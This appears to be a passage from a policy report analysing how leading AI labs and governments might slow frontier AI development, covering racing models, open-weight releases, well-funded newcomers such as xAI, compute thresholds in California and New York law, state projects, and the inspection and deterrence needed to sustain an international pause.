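In theory, openness could also slow developers down. The three labs in Gan's model race because each wants the commercial prize and takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. Gan then supposes that every lab publishes all its findings about capability immediately, so they all work from one shared frontier.

No lab can now get ahead. If one does more research, all three arrive earlier by the same amount, and each still has a one-in-three chance of the prize. Each lab also has reason to count the full danger. An extra unit of research from one lab brings the common arrival date forward by a third as much as an extra unit from each of the three would, and adds a third as much danger. Since both shrink in proportion, each lab weighs the benefit against the danger as the three would if they decided together.

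In symbols, let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. Labs stop slowing down at the point where:

- V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π when they race
- V = r when they publish everything

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the value of a month's head start in the contest, and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the racing value of 8.3 percent a month, the danger that each lab ignores accounts for 0.5, and the contest accounts for 7.5.

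The contest is therefore the main obstacle. Without it, if the labs still kept their findings private, each would cut its research to 0.33 percent of its compute, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If they instead published everything, research would fall to 0.06 percent of compute and the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent, the same as under the common rule.

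Real releases fall well short of this ideal. Gan notes that a lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. In the model, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so delaying publication by four months could improve its odds by up to 35 percent.

Developers also leave much of what they know out of their releases. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Other developers can run and adapt these models but cannot see exactly how to build a successor. A Swiss public consortium has published the weights, data and training code of a national model, but that model was well behind the frontier.

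Published findings also reach foreign rivals, an effect Gan leaves out of the model. Publication could slow American labs while giving their best methods to a foreign state project that had no intention of slowing down. Gan observes that sharing only among domestic labs would need a limit on foreign access, and nobody can enforce such a limit on a file that anyone can download.

The leading developers keep their best work private while their followers publish, which is an even larger difference from the ideal. A leader can learn from an open release without sharing its own work, so it can still get ahead and has as much reason to race as before. For a group of incumbents trying to hold back, publishing some findings late could be worse than publishing nothing, because it would help outsiders catch up without ending the contest among the incumbents.

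### The July dispute over restrictions

Kimi K3's release in July led some American officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, technology companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter defending open models. PPC Land counted 77 organisations among the first signatories. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft organised the letter and that the number of signatories later reached 235 companies.

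The letter's signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can fail or be misused without outsiders noticing. They said that relying on a few closed models also creates single points of failure, while open models let many researchers look for weaknesses and build safeguards. They wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying, without broad limits on distillation.

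OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first. The day before it appeared, Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", though he did not directly oppose a ban (Fortune, 2026). Both companies signed within days, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business.

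Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

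He disagreed with the letter about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted pre-release tests to settle such questions.

Sacks objected that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. They do, but their rules can still keep small companies out. In his statement, Amodei endorses exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. That would spare most small developers the expense of complying, but it would not help a newcomer whose model can compete with the incumbents' best.

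The same test is also harder for an open model to pass. If a closed model gives dangerous answers, its developer can block them with filters and watch for suspicious customers. An open-weight developer has to assume that someone will remove any safeguards, so it must either make the model itself safe or not release it. A neutral rule would therefore favour closed developers, including Anthropic, but at least part of this advantage reflects a real difference in safety, because filters that users can remove provide less protection.

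Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, even though a ban would have protected Anthropic more directly than tests that also apply to its own models. This weakens the accusation about motives. Many signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent data centres to them.

Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a foreign-policy research centre, called a ban the only indefensible position and thought the other two positions did not differ much. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

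Even if the United States made testing mandatory, regulators could not stop a Chinese lab from publishing an untested model or an attacker from downloading it. They could forbid American companies to host the model, which would reduce its commercial use. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons because they endanger China too.

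### The frontier and what lies behind it

Open-weight models have rarely been the most capable overall. On 1 September, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla. Open models have led individual tests, including DeepSWE and a ranking for building websites. But closed models are far ahead on very long tasks, which are probably more relevant to the danger that AI will speed up its own development. For now, open weights mostly spread abilities that closed developers reached first.

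Open-weight models may catch up with closed ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. If closed developers slowed to half speed, open models would catch up in about five. Open-weight developers may progress more slowly as they run out of closed models to copy, so these are probably the shortest plausible times.

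Whether open models lead or follow matters most for the risk of people losing control of an AI system. If that risk comes mainly from the most capable model, an open model several months behind adds little to it directly. But if a slowdown let an open model take the lead, everyone would have the most capable model at once, and anyone with enough compute could build on it. Incumbents could then no longer control the pace by agreeing among themselves. To avoid this, they would need to limit open releases or resume work before an open model took the lead.

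The risk of misuse depends on when an attacker can get a sufficiently capable model without safeguards. Suppose closed developers would reach a dangerous ability in January and open-weight developers would reach it in May. If the closed developers slow down and reach it in May instead, while the open-weight developers work independently and keep to their schedule, an attacker can still download a model with that ability in May. The slowdown doesn't delay the danger, and it removes the four months in which defenders could have used a closed model to prepare. Slowing down would delay the danger only if open-weight developers depended on the closed developers' work and slowed down too.

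Losing those months would matter more in some fields than in others. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks, so early access to a strong closed model could help them a great deal. Four months would be far too short to develop, make and distribute a vaccine, so preventing the release of a dangerous open model would protect against a biological attack much better than giving defenders a short head start.

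## Well-funded newcomers

Elon Musk founded xAI on 9 March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He announced the company to the public in July.

The pause proposed in the letter covered only systems stronger than GPT-4, so xAI would have been free to catch up. Its first model, Grok 1, came out in November 2023 and was well below that level. A six-month pause would have ended in September, too soon for xAI to undermine it, but a two-year pause could have given xAI enough time.

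### How fast xAI caught up

| Date | Money and chips | Models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $135 million raised | Grok 1, well below GPT-4 |
| May–August 2024 | $6 billion raised | Grok-2, slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in xAI's own tests |
| December 2024–February 2025 | another $6 billion; about 200,000 chips | Grok 3, ahead of GPT-4o in xAI's mathematics and science tests |
| July 2025 | $10 billion, half of it borrowed | Grok 4, about level with OpenAI's o3 |

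The comparison with o3 doesn't depend on xAI's own tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Grok 4 and o3 both scored 2.51, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month after Grok 4, scored 2.65. The best models were improving by about 0.55 points a year, so xAI was roughly three months behind OpenAI.

xAI took 28 months and about $22 billion to get that close to the frontier, which kept advancing in the meantime. If the frontier had stopped at GPT-4 in March 2023, xAI would have reached it with Grok-2, after 17 months. That is within the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research, so a newcomer founded at the start of such a slowdown could catch up before it ended.

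Since then xAI has stayed close behind the leading developers. Musk had promised that its next major model, Grok 5, would be the best in the world on every measure. He planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not appeared by early December, when several versions of Grok 4.8 were in testing, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). In November Musk admitted that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months.

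A lack of chips cannot explain the delay. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026), citing Epoch AI, put xAI's Colossus site in Memphis at 670,000 AI chips and 1.29 gigawatts, with an estimated capital cost of $48.7 billion. But all 11 researchers who founded the company with Musk had left by the end of March 2026, and its engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the software that trains and runs its models. Money and chips got xAI close to the leaders quickly, but passing them seems to take research that is harder to buy.

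### What made the speed possible

Musk could draw on his other companies. In December 2023, when chips were scarce, he had Nvidia send X, his social network, 12,000 chips reserved for the carmaker Tesla. In 2025, his rocket company, SpaceX, agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, and it bought xAI in February 2026.

Musk also didn't wait for the electricity grid, taking a legal risk that few companies would accept to save a year. xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days and ran it partly on portable gas generators while it was still negotiating for power. Environmental groups said it lacked permits for the generators. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the second Colossus site had 59 gas turbines without federal air permits, and civil rights groups had already sued.

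xAI's founding researchers came largely from the incumbents, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the company did not have to rediscover how to train a large model. Musk also testified in April 2026 that xAI had partly used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. That makes Grok's rise weaker evidence of what a newcomer could do if incumbents stopped releasing new models.

Repeating all this would be harder now. Colossus cost about $73,000 per chip, including buildings and power equipment, so a company with $2 billion would have to spend all of it to build a site with about 27,000 chips. It would also have to wait for memory chips and power. Android Authority reported in December that, according to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the world's available memory-chip capacity. The International Energy Agency lists delayed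 grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the limits on new data centres.

Newcomers can avoid most of the wait by renting computing power, if anyone has capacity to spare. SpaceX rents out a large part of its computing power, and its biggest known tenant is an incumbent, Anthropic. 新智元 reports, from SpaceX's filings with American regulators, that the two companies' agreements cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips, equal to nearly half the number Heffernan gives for Colossus. Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing capacity, a rate at which a newcomer with $2 billion would run out of money in about nine weeks.

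A slowdown could change this. Suppose Anthropic cut its research and gave up 100,000 of those chips. SpaceX could use them to train Grok or rent them to another company, and Reflection AI, one of the newcomers, is already a SpaceX customer. The chips, buildings and power supply would be ready, so this leakage could begin within weeks, unless Anthropic kept the chips to serve its own customers.

### The other new companies

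None of the other prominent newcomers has had anything like xAI's resources. The table shows where they stood at the end of 2025.

| Company | Founders and early staff | Disclosed funding | Results by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and others | about $3 billion | no product |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, and many OpenAI colleagues | about $2 billion | a service for customising open-weight models |
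| Reflection AI (2024) | two former Google DeepMind researchers | about $2 billion | a coding assistant, with an open-weight frontier model planned |
| Project Prometheus (2025) | Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj, with staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta | $6.2 billion | none public |

Project Prometheus is the best funded of the four, but it works mainly on AI for engineering and industry, so it may never compete for the most capable general model. Safe Superintelligence is the hardest to judge because it set out to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Incumbents could not tell from its lack of products whether it was far behind.

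These companies also lose people to the incumbents. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025, and several founding members of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Kyle Kosic left OpenAI to help found xAI in 2023, went back to OpenAI a year later, and joined Project Prometheus in 2026. An incumbent that kept hiring during a slowdown could hold on to some of the people a newcomer needs, if they were content to do safety work or build products.

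### Whether restraint has driven people away

Safety disputes have produced new companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Sutskever joined the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 and left the company in May 2024. A month later he announced Safe Superintelligence, promising to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

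These people wanted more caution than they thought their employer was showing. There is no clear public case of researchers leaving OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 because the company had slowed down, or of investors moving their money to a newcomer for that reason. The lack of such cases is weak evidence that a longer slowdown would be harmless, because the slowdowns so far have been short and people who leave a company for being too careful rarely say so publicly.

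People who leave a developer to found a more cautious one can still speed up the race. Anthropic began as a cautious newcomer and became one of the companies that others have to keep up with. If an agreement among leading developers didn't satisfy their most worried employees, those employees might leave for new laboratories, each of which would need compute and results to survive.

### The cost of matching a frontier that stands still

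In November 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it receives further training. Developers would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Such limits would temporarily pause some of the leading developers' progress, giving newcomers a fixed level to catch up to.

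Fixed targets get cheaper to reach because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast this happens with a simple formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from using more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share the same methods, give an average estimate of 0.168 for k. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

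Suppose the best model took 10^26 operations to train and leading developers then stop building better ones. The next table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, and rents for $2 an hour.

| Time the frontier has stood still | Operations needed to match it | Chips needed for a three-month run | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
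| none | 10 × 10^25 | 32,000 | $140 million |
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10^25 | 13,000 | $57 million |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | $23 million |
| 2 years | 0.3 × 10^25 | 900 | $4 million |

A moving frontier is much harder to match than one that has stopped. At the old rate of 0.55 points a year, better methods supply a little over half of the improvement, and a developer that wants to keep up has to multiply its training compute by about 4.5 each year to supply the rest. Even a partial slowdown could stop the cost of entry from rising, because at half the old rate better methods alone would be enough to keep up, and the compute needed would stay about constant.

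The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates for the three Llama families were four, five and 20 times a year, and the full range ran from no improvement to 50 times. At a fourfold rate, matching the frontier after a year would still take a quarter of the original compute.

Recent evidence supports the importance of methods. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included some models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, though he still considers compute an important foundation of AI research. The strongest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), noted that McCandlish's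 statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more compute.

A newcomer doesn't automatically get the better methods, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best ones secret. It has to discover them, hire someone who knows them or wait for an open-weight developer to publish something similar. Discovering them takes experiments, which can use far more compute than the final training run. The sixfold rate also comes from years when every leading company was racing. If incumbents cut their research and the yearly gain fell to 2.5 times, a newcomer would need 40 percent of the original compute after a year instead of 17 percent.

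Some methods also work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which the same technique saves about 10 percent in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A newcomer limited to small runs would gain less than the table implies, and might not discover that the technique was worth having. This should matter less to a company one year behind, whose training run would still be large, than to one trying to match the frontier with 900 chips.

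A newcomer that matches the best public model may still be behind an incumbent's unreleased ones. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the last is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An incumbent with a finished model in reserve could release it when a newcomer caught up, much as Saudi Arabia could flood the oil market. Investors who expected this might not fund the newcomer. But the threat works only if the incumbent thinks the model is safe enough to release, and a restraint agreement might forbid releasing it.

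### Which newcomers the law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control.

Every frontier developer has to publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Only large developers have to publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to them.

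A rich company without revenue therefore escapes the heaviest duties. With $3 billion from investors and nothing to sell, a company in Safe Superintelligence's position could train a model with ten times the threshold amount of compute without having to publish a safety framework. If it then began selling the model in February 2027 and earned $2 billion by December, it would not become a large developer until January 2028. xAI probably would not have escaped these duties, because Musk already controlled X, which had billions of dollars in revenue.

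New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. The Paypers reported in November that companies above it will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered more newcomers, because it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Later amendments replaced this spending test with the revenue threshold.

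The compute threshold leaves a second gap, which widens during a slowdown. In the example above, a newcomer could match a 10^26 model after six months with less than half the compute, and the California law would not treat it as a frontier developer. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said that 10^26 misses some capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

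That would help for a limited time. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations falls below 10^25 after about 15 months. And if "large" still referred to revenue, a newcomer without customers would avoid the heavier duties however low the compute threshold was set. A spending threshold would also become less useful, since renting the compute for the final training run needed to match the frontier after a year would cost far less than $100 million.

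backslashN sees the same difficulty for proposals that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a company can train a dangerous model on fewer chips than inspectors look for, they may not know that the company exists.

Regulators could cover a newcomer regardless of its revenue or compute by testing what its model can do. Pretraining loss is one possible measure, but Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A newcomer could stay within a limit on loss while making its model much more capable through reinforcement learning, so regulators would need direct tests as well.

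### Coverage and competition

Critics say licensing protects established companies, and they have a good case where a developer needs permission before it can train or release a model. A newcomer that spends $1 billion a year and has no revenue would spend $250 million during a three-month wait for a licence, or an eighth of its money if it has raised $2 billion. An incumbent would keep earning from the models it already sells during the same wait. Regulators are also likely to learn what a safe model looks like from the incumbents, whose methods may then become the standard.

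The objection is much weaker against the duties in the California and New York laws, which don't require developers to get permission. A company that can raise $2 billion can afford to write a safety framework and report its accidents. Exempting less capable models, as Amodei suggests, would spare most universities and small startups. Revenue is a poor way to identify companies that need protection from regulatory costs, because a laboratory can have billions in the bank and little revenue.

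A newcomer that falls outside today's laws gains little advantage in speed, since neither law limits how fast developers may work. The exemption would matter much more if Congress adopted Amodei's waiting period and used the same definitions, because a newcomer with no revenue would not have to wait.

Under a restraint agreement, a licence that delays a newcomer by a year reduces leakage, but it does so by keeping a competitor out of the market, which harms competition. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the newcomer's model would be, which regulators can only judge by testing it. They could reduce the harm to competition by requiring disclosure and outside testing of every sufficiently capable model, paying for the tests of companies without revenue, and requiring permission only when a model fails. A newcomer would then lose a few weeks if its model was safe, but would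 have to wait, as an incumbent would, if it was dangerous.

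## State projects and agreements between governments

The US government bought El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. Its roughly 44,500 processors could also train AI models, and the machine has no customers. A government that funded a frontier AI model the same way would not need sales or investors.

The usual ways of discouraging an outsider, such as a price war or the release of a stronger model that an incumbent has held in reserve, work badly against a state project because taxes fund it. Governments can also get chips and power ahead of other buyers. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government contracts first.

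Restraint helps a state project differently from a fringe firm, which grows by taking customers that incumbents have turned away. It may free chips and researchers for the state project, and it makes the project more worthwhile. While companies improve their models every few months, most governments do better to buy from them than to start years behind. If the companies stopped improving their models for two years, a government could hope to build something its opponents could not buy. Even a lead of a few months might be worth having if it let an intelligence agency break into foreign networks before anyone fixed the vulnerabilities.

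However, a government can also sign a treaty and bind every company in its territory to it. The same state could therefore be the most stubborn outsider or bring a whole industry into the agreement.

### What governments could build

Companies own most of the world's AI computing. They held about 80 percent of the capacity in Epoch AI's 2025 count of AI supercomputers, which covered only part of the world's total. The table shows some of the largest public machines running at the end of 2025 and what governments had announced or approved by then. Some of the planned sites may have opened since.

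| Country or region | Running | Announced or approved |
|---|---|---|
| United States | El Capitan, about 44,500 AMD processors | 110,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory |
| European Union | JUPITER in Germany, about 24,000 Nvidia chips | up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, with €20 billion in funding |
| Britain | Isambard-AI, about 5,400 Nvidia chips | a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030 |
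| Japan and South Korea | ABCI 3.0 in Japan, about 6,100 Nvidia chips | about 50,000 Nvidia chips for the South Korean government |
| Gulf states | none of the new Abu Dhabi campus | a 5-gigawatt campus, with the first 0.2 gigawatts due in 2026 |
| China | no reliable public count | a state chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) |

Several governments already own enough computing for one large training run. A run of 10^26 operations would take 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips about three months. The El Capitan supercomputer, whose processors are rated roughly as fast as H100s, could finish in a little over two months if the software worked equally well and the laboratory put its weapons research aside. JUPITER would need about four months and Isambard-AI about 18.

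To sustain a research programme beyond a single training run, a government would also need compute for experiments and people who have trained such models before. xAI still trails the leaders even though its Colossus site has about 670,000 chips, 15 times as many processors as El Capitan. A single European gigafactory would be about a seventh the size of Colossus.

If private labs slowed down, only the United States and China could plausibly take over frontier work within a year or so, and both would have to rely on their companies. The US government has few staff of its own who could do this work. In August 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. That would be enough to test frontier models but not nearly enough to build them. The government would more likely hire an existing developer than build its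 own team. A restraint law that exempted military and intelligence contracts could let the same researchers continue at full speed in the same data centres, out of public view.

China has money and good researchers but too few advanced chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. He said there were few orders for it because China is trying to build its own chips, though he thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". Beijing could ease the shortage by pooling the chips that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others now use separately. Together they could train a larger model than any of them could alone, but they would have less computing power left for customers.

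The Gulf states have plenty of money and energy but depend on imported chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or the equivalent, to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. Washington has considerable influence over how far a Gulf project gets because it can refuse further shipments, but recovering chips already exported would be much harder.

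Mistral, a European company, could put public machines to use. Its Large 4 model is roughly a generation behind the frontier. If the frontier stopped advancing, Mistral and a European government could probably reach it within a year or two, sooner than most Asian or Gulf projects.

### A treaty to halt development

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

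The draft sets three main limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the maximum of 10^24 operations, which is itself a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. The cap on chips makes the training limit enforceable, because 16 H100s would need about five years to perform that many operations. Someone who wanted to finish in three months would have to hide about 320 H100s, which would fit in 40 ordinary servers and cost about $10 million. A government could easily afford that, so inspectors would have to find quite small sites.

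Training limits also weaken as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold each year, then in about two and a half years a run of 10^24 operations could match a model trained today with 10^26. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms too. Such research is harder to police than chips because a few people can test an idea on a small machine. The restriction would also stop some useful work.

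The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the treaty, and other powerful states could join later. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to sign once the two largest powers have. Countries that hesitate could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refuse could face economic sanctions. If sanctions failed, the coalition would suppress their AI development enough to remove the threat.

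They included terms for non-members because they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause. A deal between the United States and China alone would last longer, but they expect the next closest developer to catch up, probably in a couple of years.

They acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also delay any benefits of more capable models. Whether the treaty is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is without it, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty.

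### Plan A and lab inspectors

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would allow much more progress before stopping. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only in audited clusters, and each side can see the other's research. Lifland lists both Plan A and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft among the deals the US government could try to negotiate.

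Waiting until 2029 for a deal would severely limit how far American companies could slow down before then without losing their lead. If they started 2027 eight months ahead and worked at two-thirds speed while Chinese labs stayed at full speed, their lead would run out at the beginning of 2029, just as the agreement started. If they started only three months ahead, they would lose their lead by the same date even at seven-eighths speed.

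Critics of any such deal say nobody can verify compliance yet. Countries would want devices that show how a rival uses its chips without revealing trade secrets, and those devices are not reliable enough to resist a determined government. Choussat and Khoja (2026) reply in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that people could verify compliance now through whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies.

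The inspectors could read company messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change them. They could also question staff, walk through data centres and use AI agents to search the records for violations. Companies already log most of this information to manage their chips and collect training data. Choussat and Khoja therefore think inspectors could enforce quite detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research unsupervised, or a ban on improving particular abilities after the first phase of training.

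This seems likely to work at sites the inspectors know about. A secret state project would be somewhere else, possibly on a military base, so its rivals would have to detect it by noticing that chips were missing. Choussat and Khoja would require the few large chipmakers to hand over their production and sales records. They would then compare the totals with the chips each country declares, and check satellite images and electricity use. This count would work best for new chips, because smugglers have already moved an unknown number of older ones. Even with new chips, a few hundred missing could easily look like a bookkeeping error.

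Inspections would also let each side learn how the other builds its models. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies and hackers can already steal most of this information. They may be right about determined governments, but an inspector could read the complete record and ask what it meant, whereas spies and hackers get only fragments.

American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases for more than two decades, so rivals can accept intrusive checks. But judging research is harder than counting warheads. A warhead looks much the same from one year to the next, while inspectors in an AI lab would have to decide whether an unfamiliar experiment was safety work or a way of making models more capable.

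IFP recommends preparing for an agreement before deciding whether to make one. CAISI and industry would build a data centre whose use outsiders can fully check, and test sites for verification hardware. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor another country's computing without its cooperation. This preparation would be useful even if talks failed, because governments want to know about foreign AI projects.

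### Why a pause gets harder to police

A country that restrains its own companies can make matters worse if a foreign follower keeps racing. Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* puts the probability of a catastrophe caused by either country at 80 percent when both race. A rule that requires the leader's researchers to use models that are some months old, much like Amodei's waiting period, raises that probability to 87 percent. The rule slows the leader most at the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up then. The 0.06 percent research share that was best for three American labs in Gan's other model would let a foreign follower overtake after about 14 months.

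A pause at the beginning lowers the probability more. If the leader stops for 12 months and continues its safety research, the probability falls to 29 percent. By then the follower has caught up, so the leader cannot safely extend the pause alone. If both countries pause for 24 months, the probability falls to 7 percent.

The 7 percent figure depends on the strong assumption that the first country to finish developing the most advanced AI can then remove the danger from the other country's systems. If it cannot, and both countries finish after the pause, the probability is 79 percent. In that case, a pause would achieve little unless the follower also improved its safety work.

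Gan's main result is that such an agreement becomes harder to sustain over time if both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. Suppose the follower, six months behind, restarts in secret. At the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen model, which gives the leader 12 months to discover the cheating and respond. But compute doubles every six months, which doubles research speed every year. After two years of pause, a secret project would need only 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

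To deter cheating, inspectors have to be likely enough to find it in time. If they would discover a secret project at a rate of m per month, and have w months to do so, the chance of success is:

chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−mw)

In Gan's example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret project at 3.2. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds, but if inspectors catch it, it ends up in the race and loses 1.5. A 32 percent chance of discovery therefore makes cheating worse than cooperating, on average. At the start of the pause, inspectors can reach that chance even if they take an average of 31 months to discover a secret project. As the window for detection shrinks, they have to discover projects sooner.

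Monitoring also costs money. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. In the example, that amount buys enough monitoring only while the window is at least 6.9 months long.

| Month of the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Discovery rate needed per month | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs (racing = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
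| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The two countries can therefore sustain the agreement until month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

The date is sensitive to the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering that the other has cheated, the date falls to month 10.9. If both countries commit to the leader's level of safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. If neither country added compute, the window would not shrink. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so under similar conditions it would need much cheaper monitoring or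 a limit on new chips.

A follower catches up sooner when it is similar to the leader. If it is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the main example. Whole-lab inspection could also help a secret project catch up sooner, if inspectors brought home methods that let the follower do more of its own research. If 41 percent of the follower's early progress comes from the leader, rather than 81 percent, the agreement ends at month 2.5.

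A country that cheated despite this kind of deterrence would still succeed 68 percent of the time, which would do little to reassure a government that feared a surprise. Reducing the success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring at the start, at more than three times the price either country would accept.

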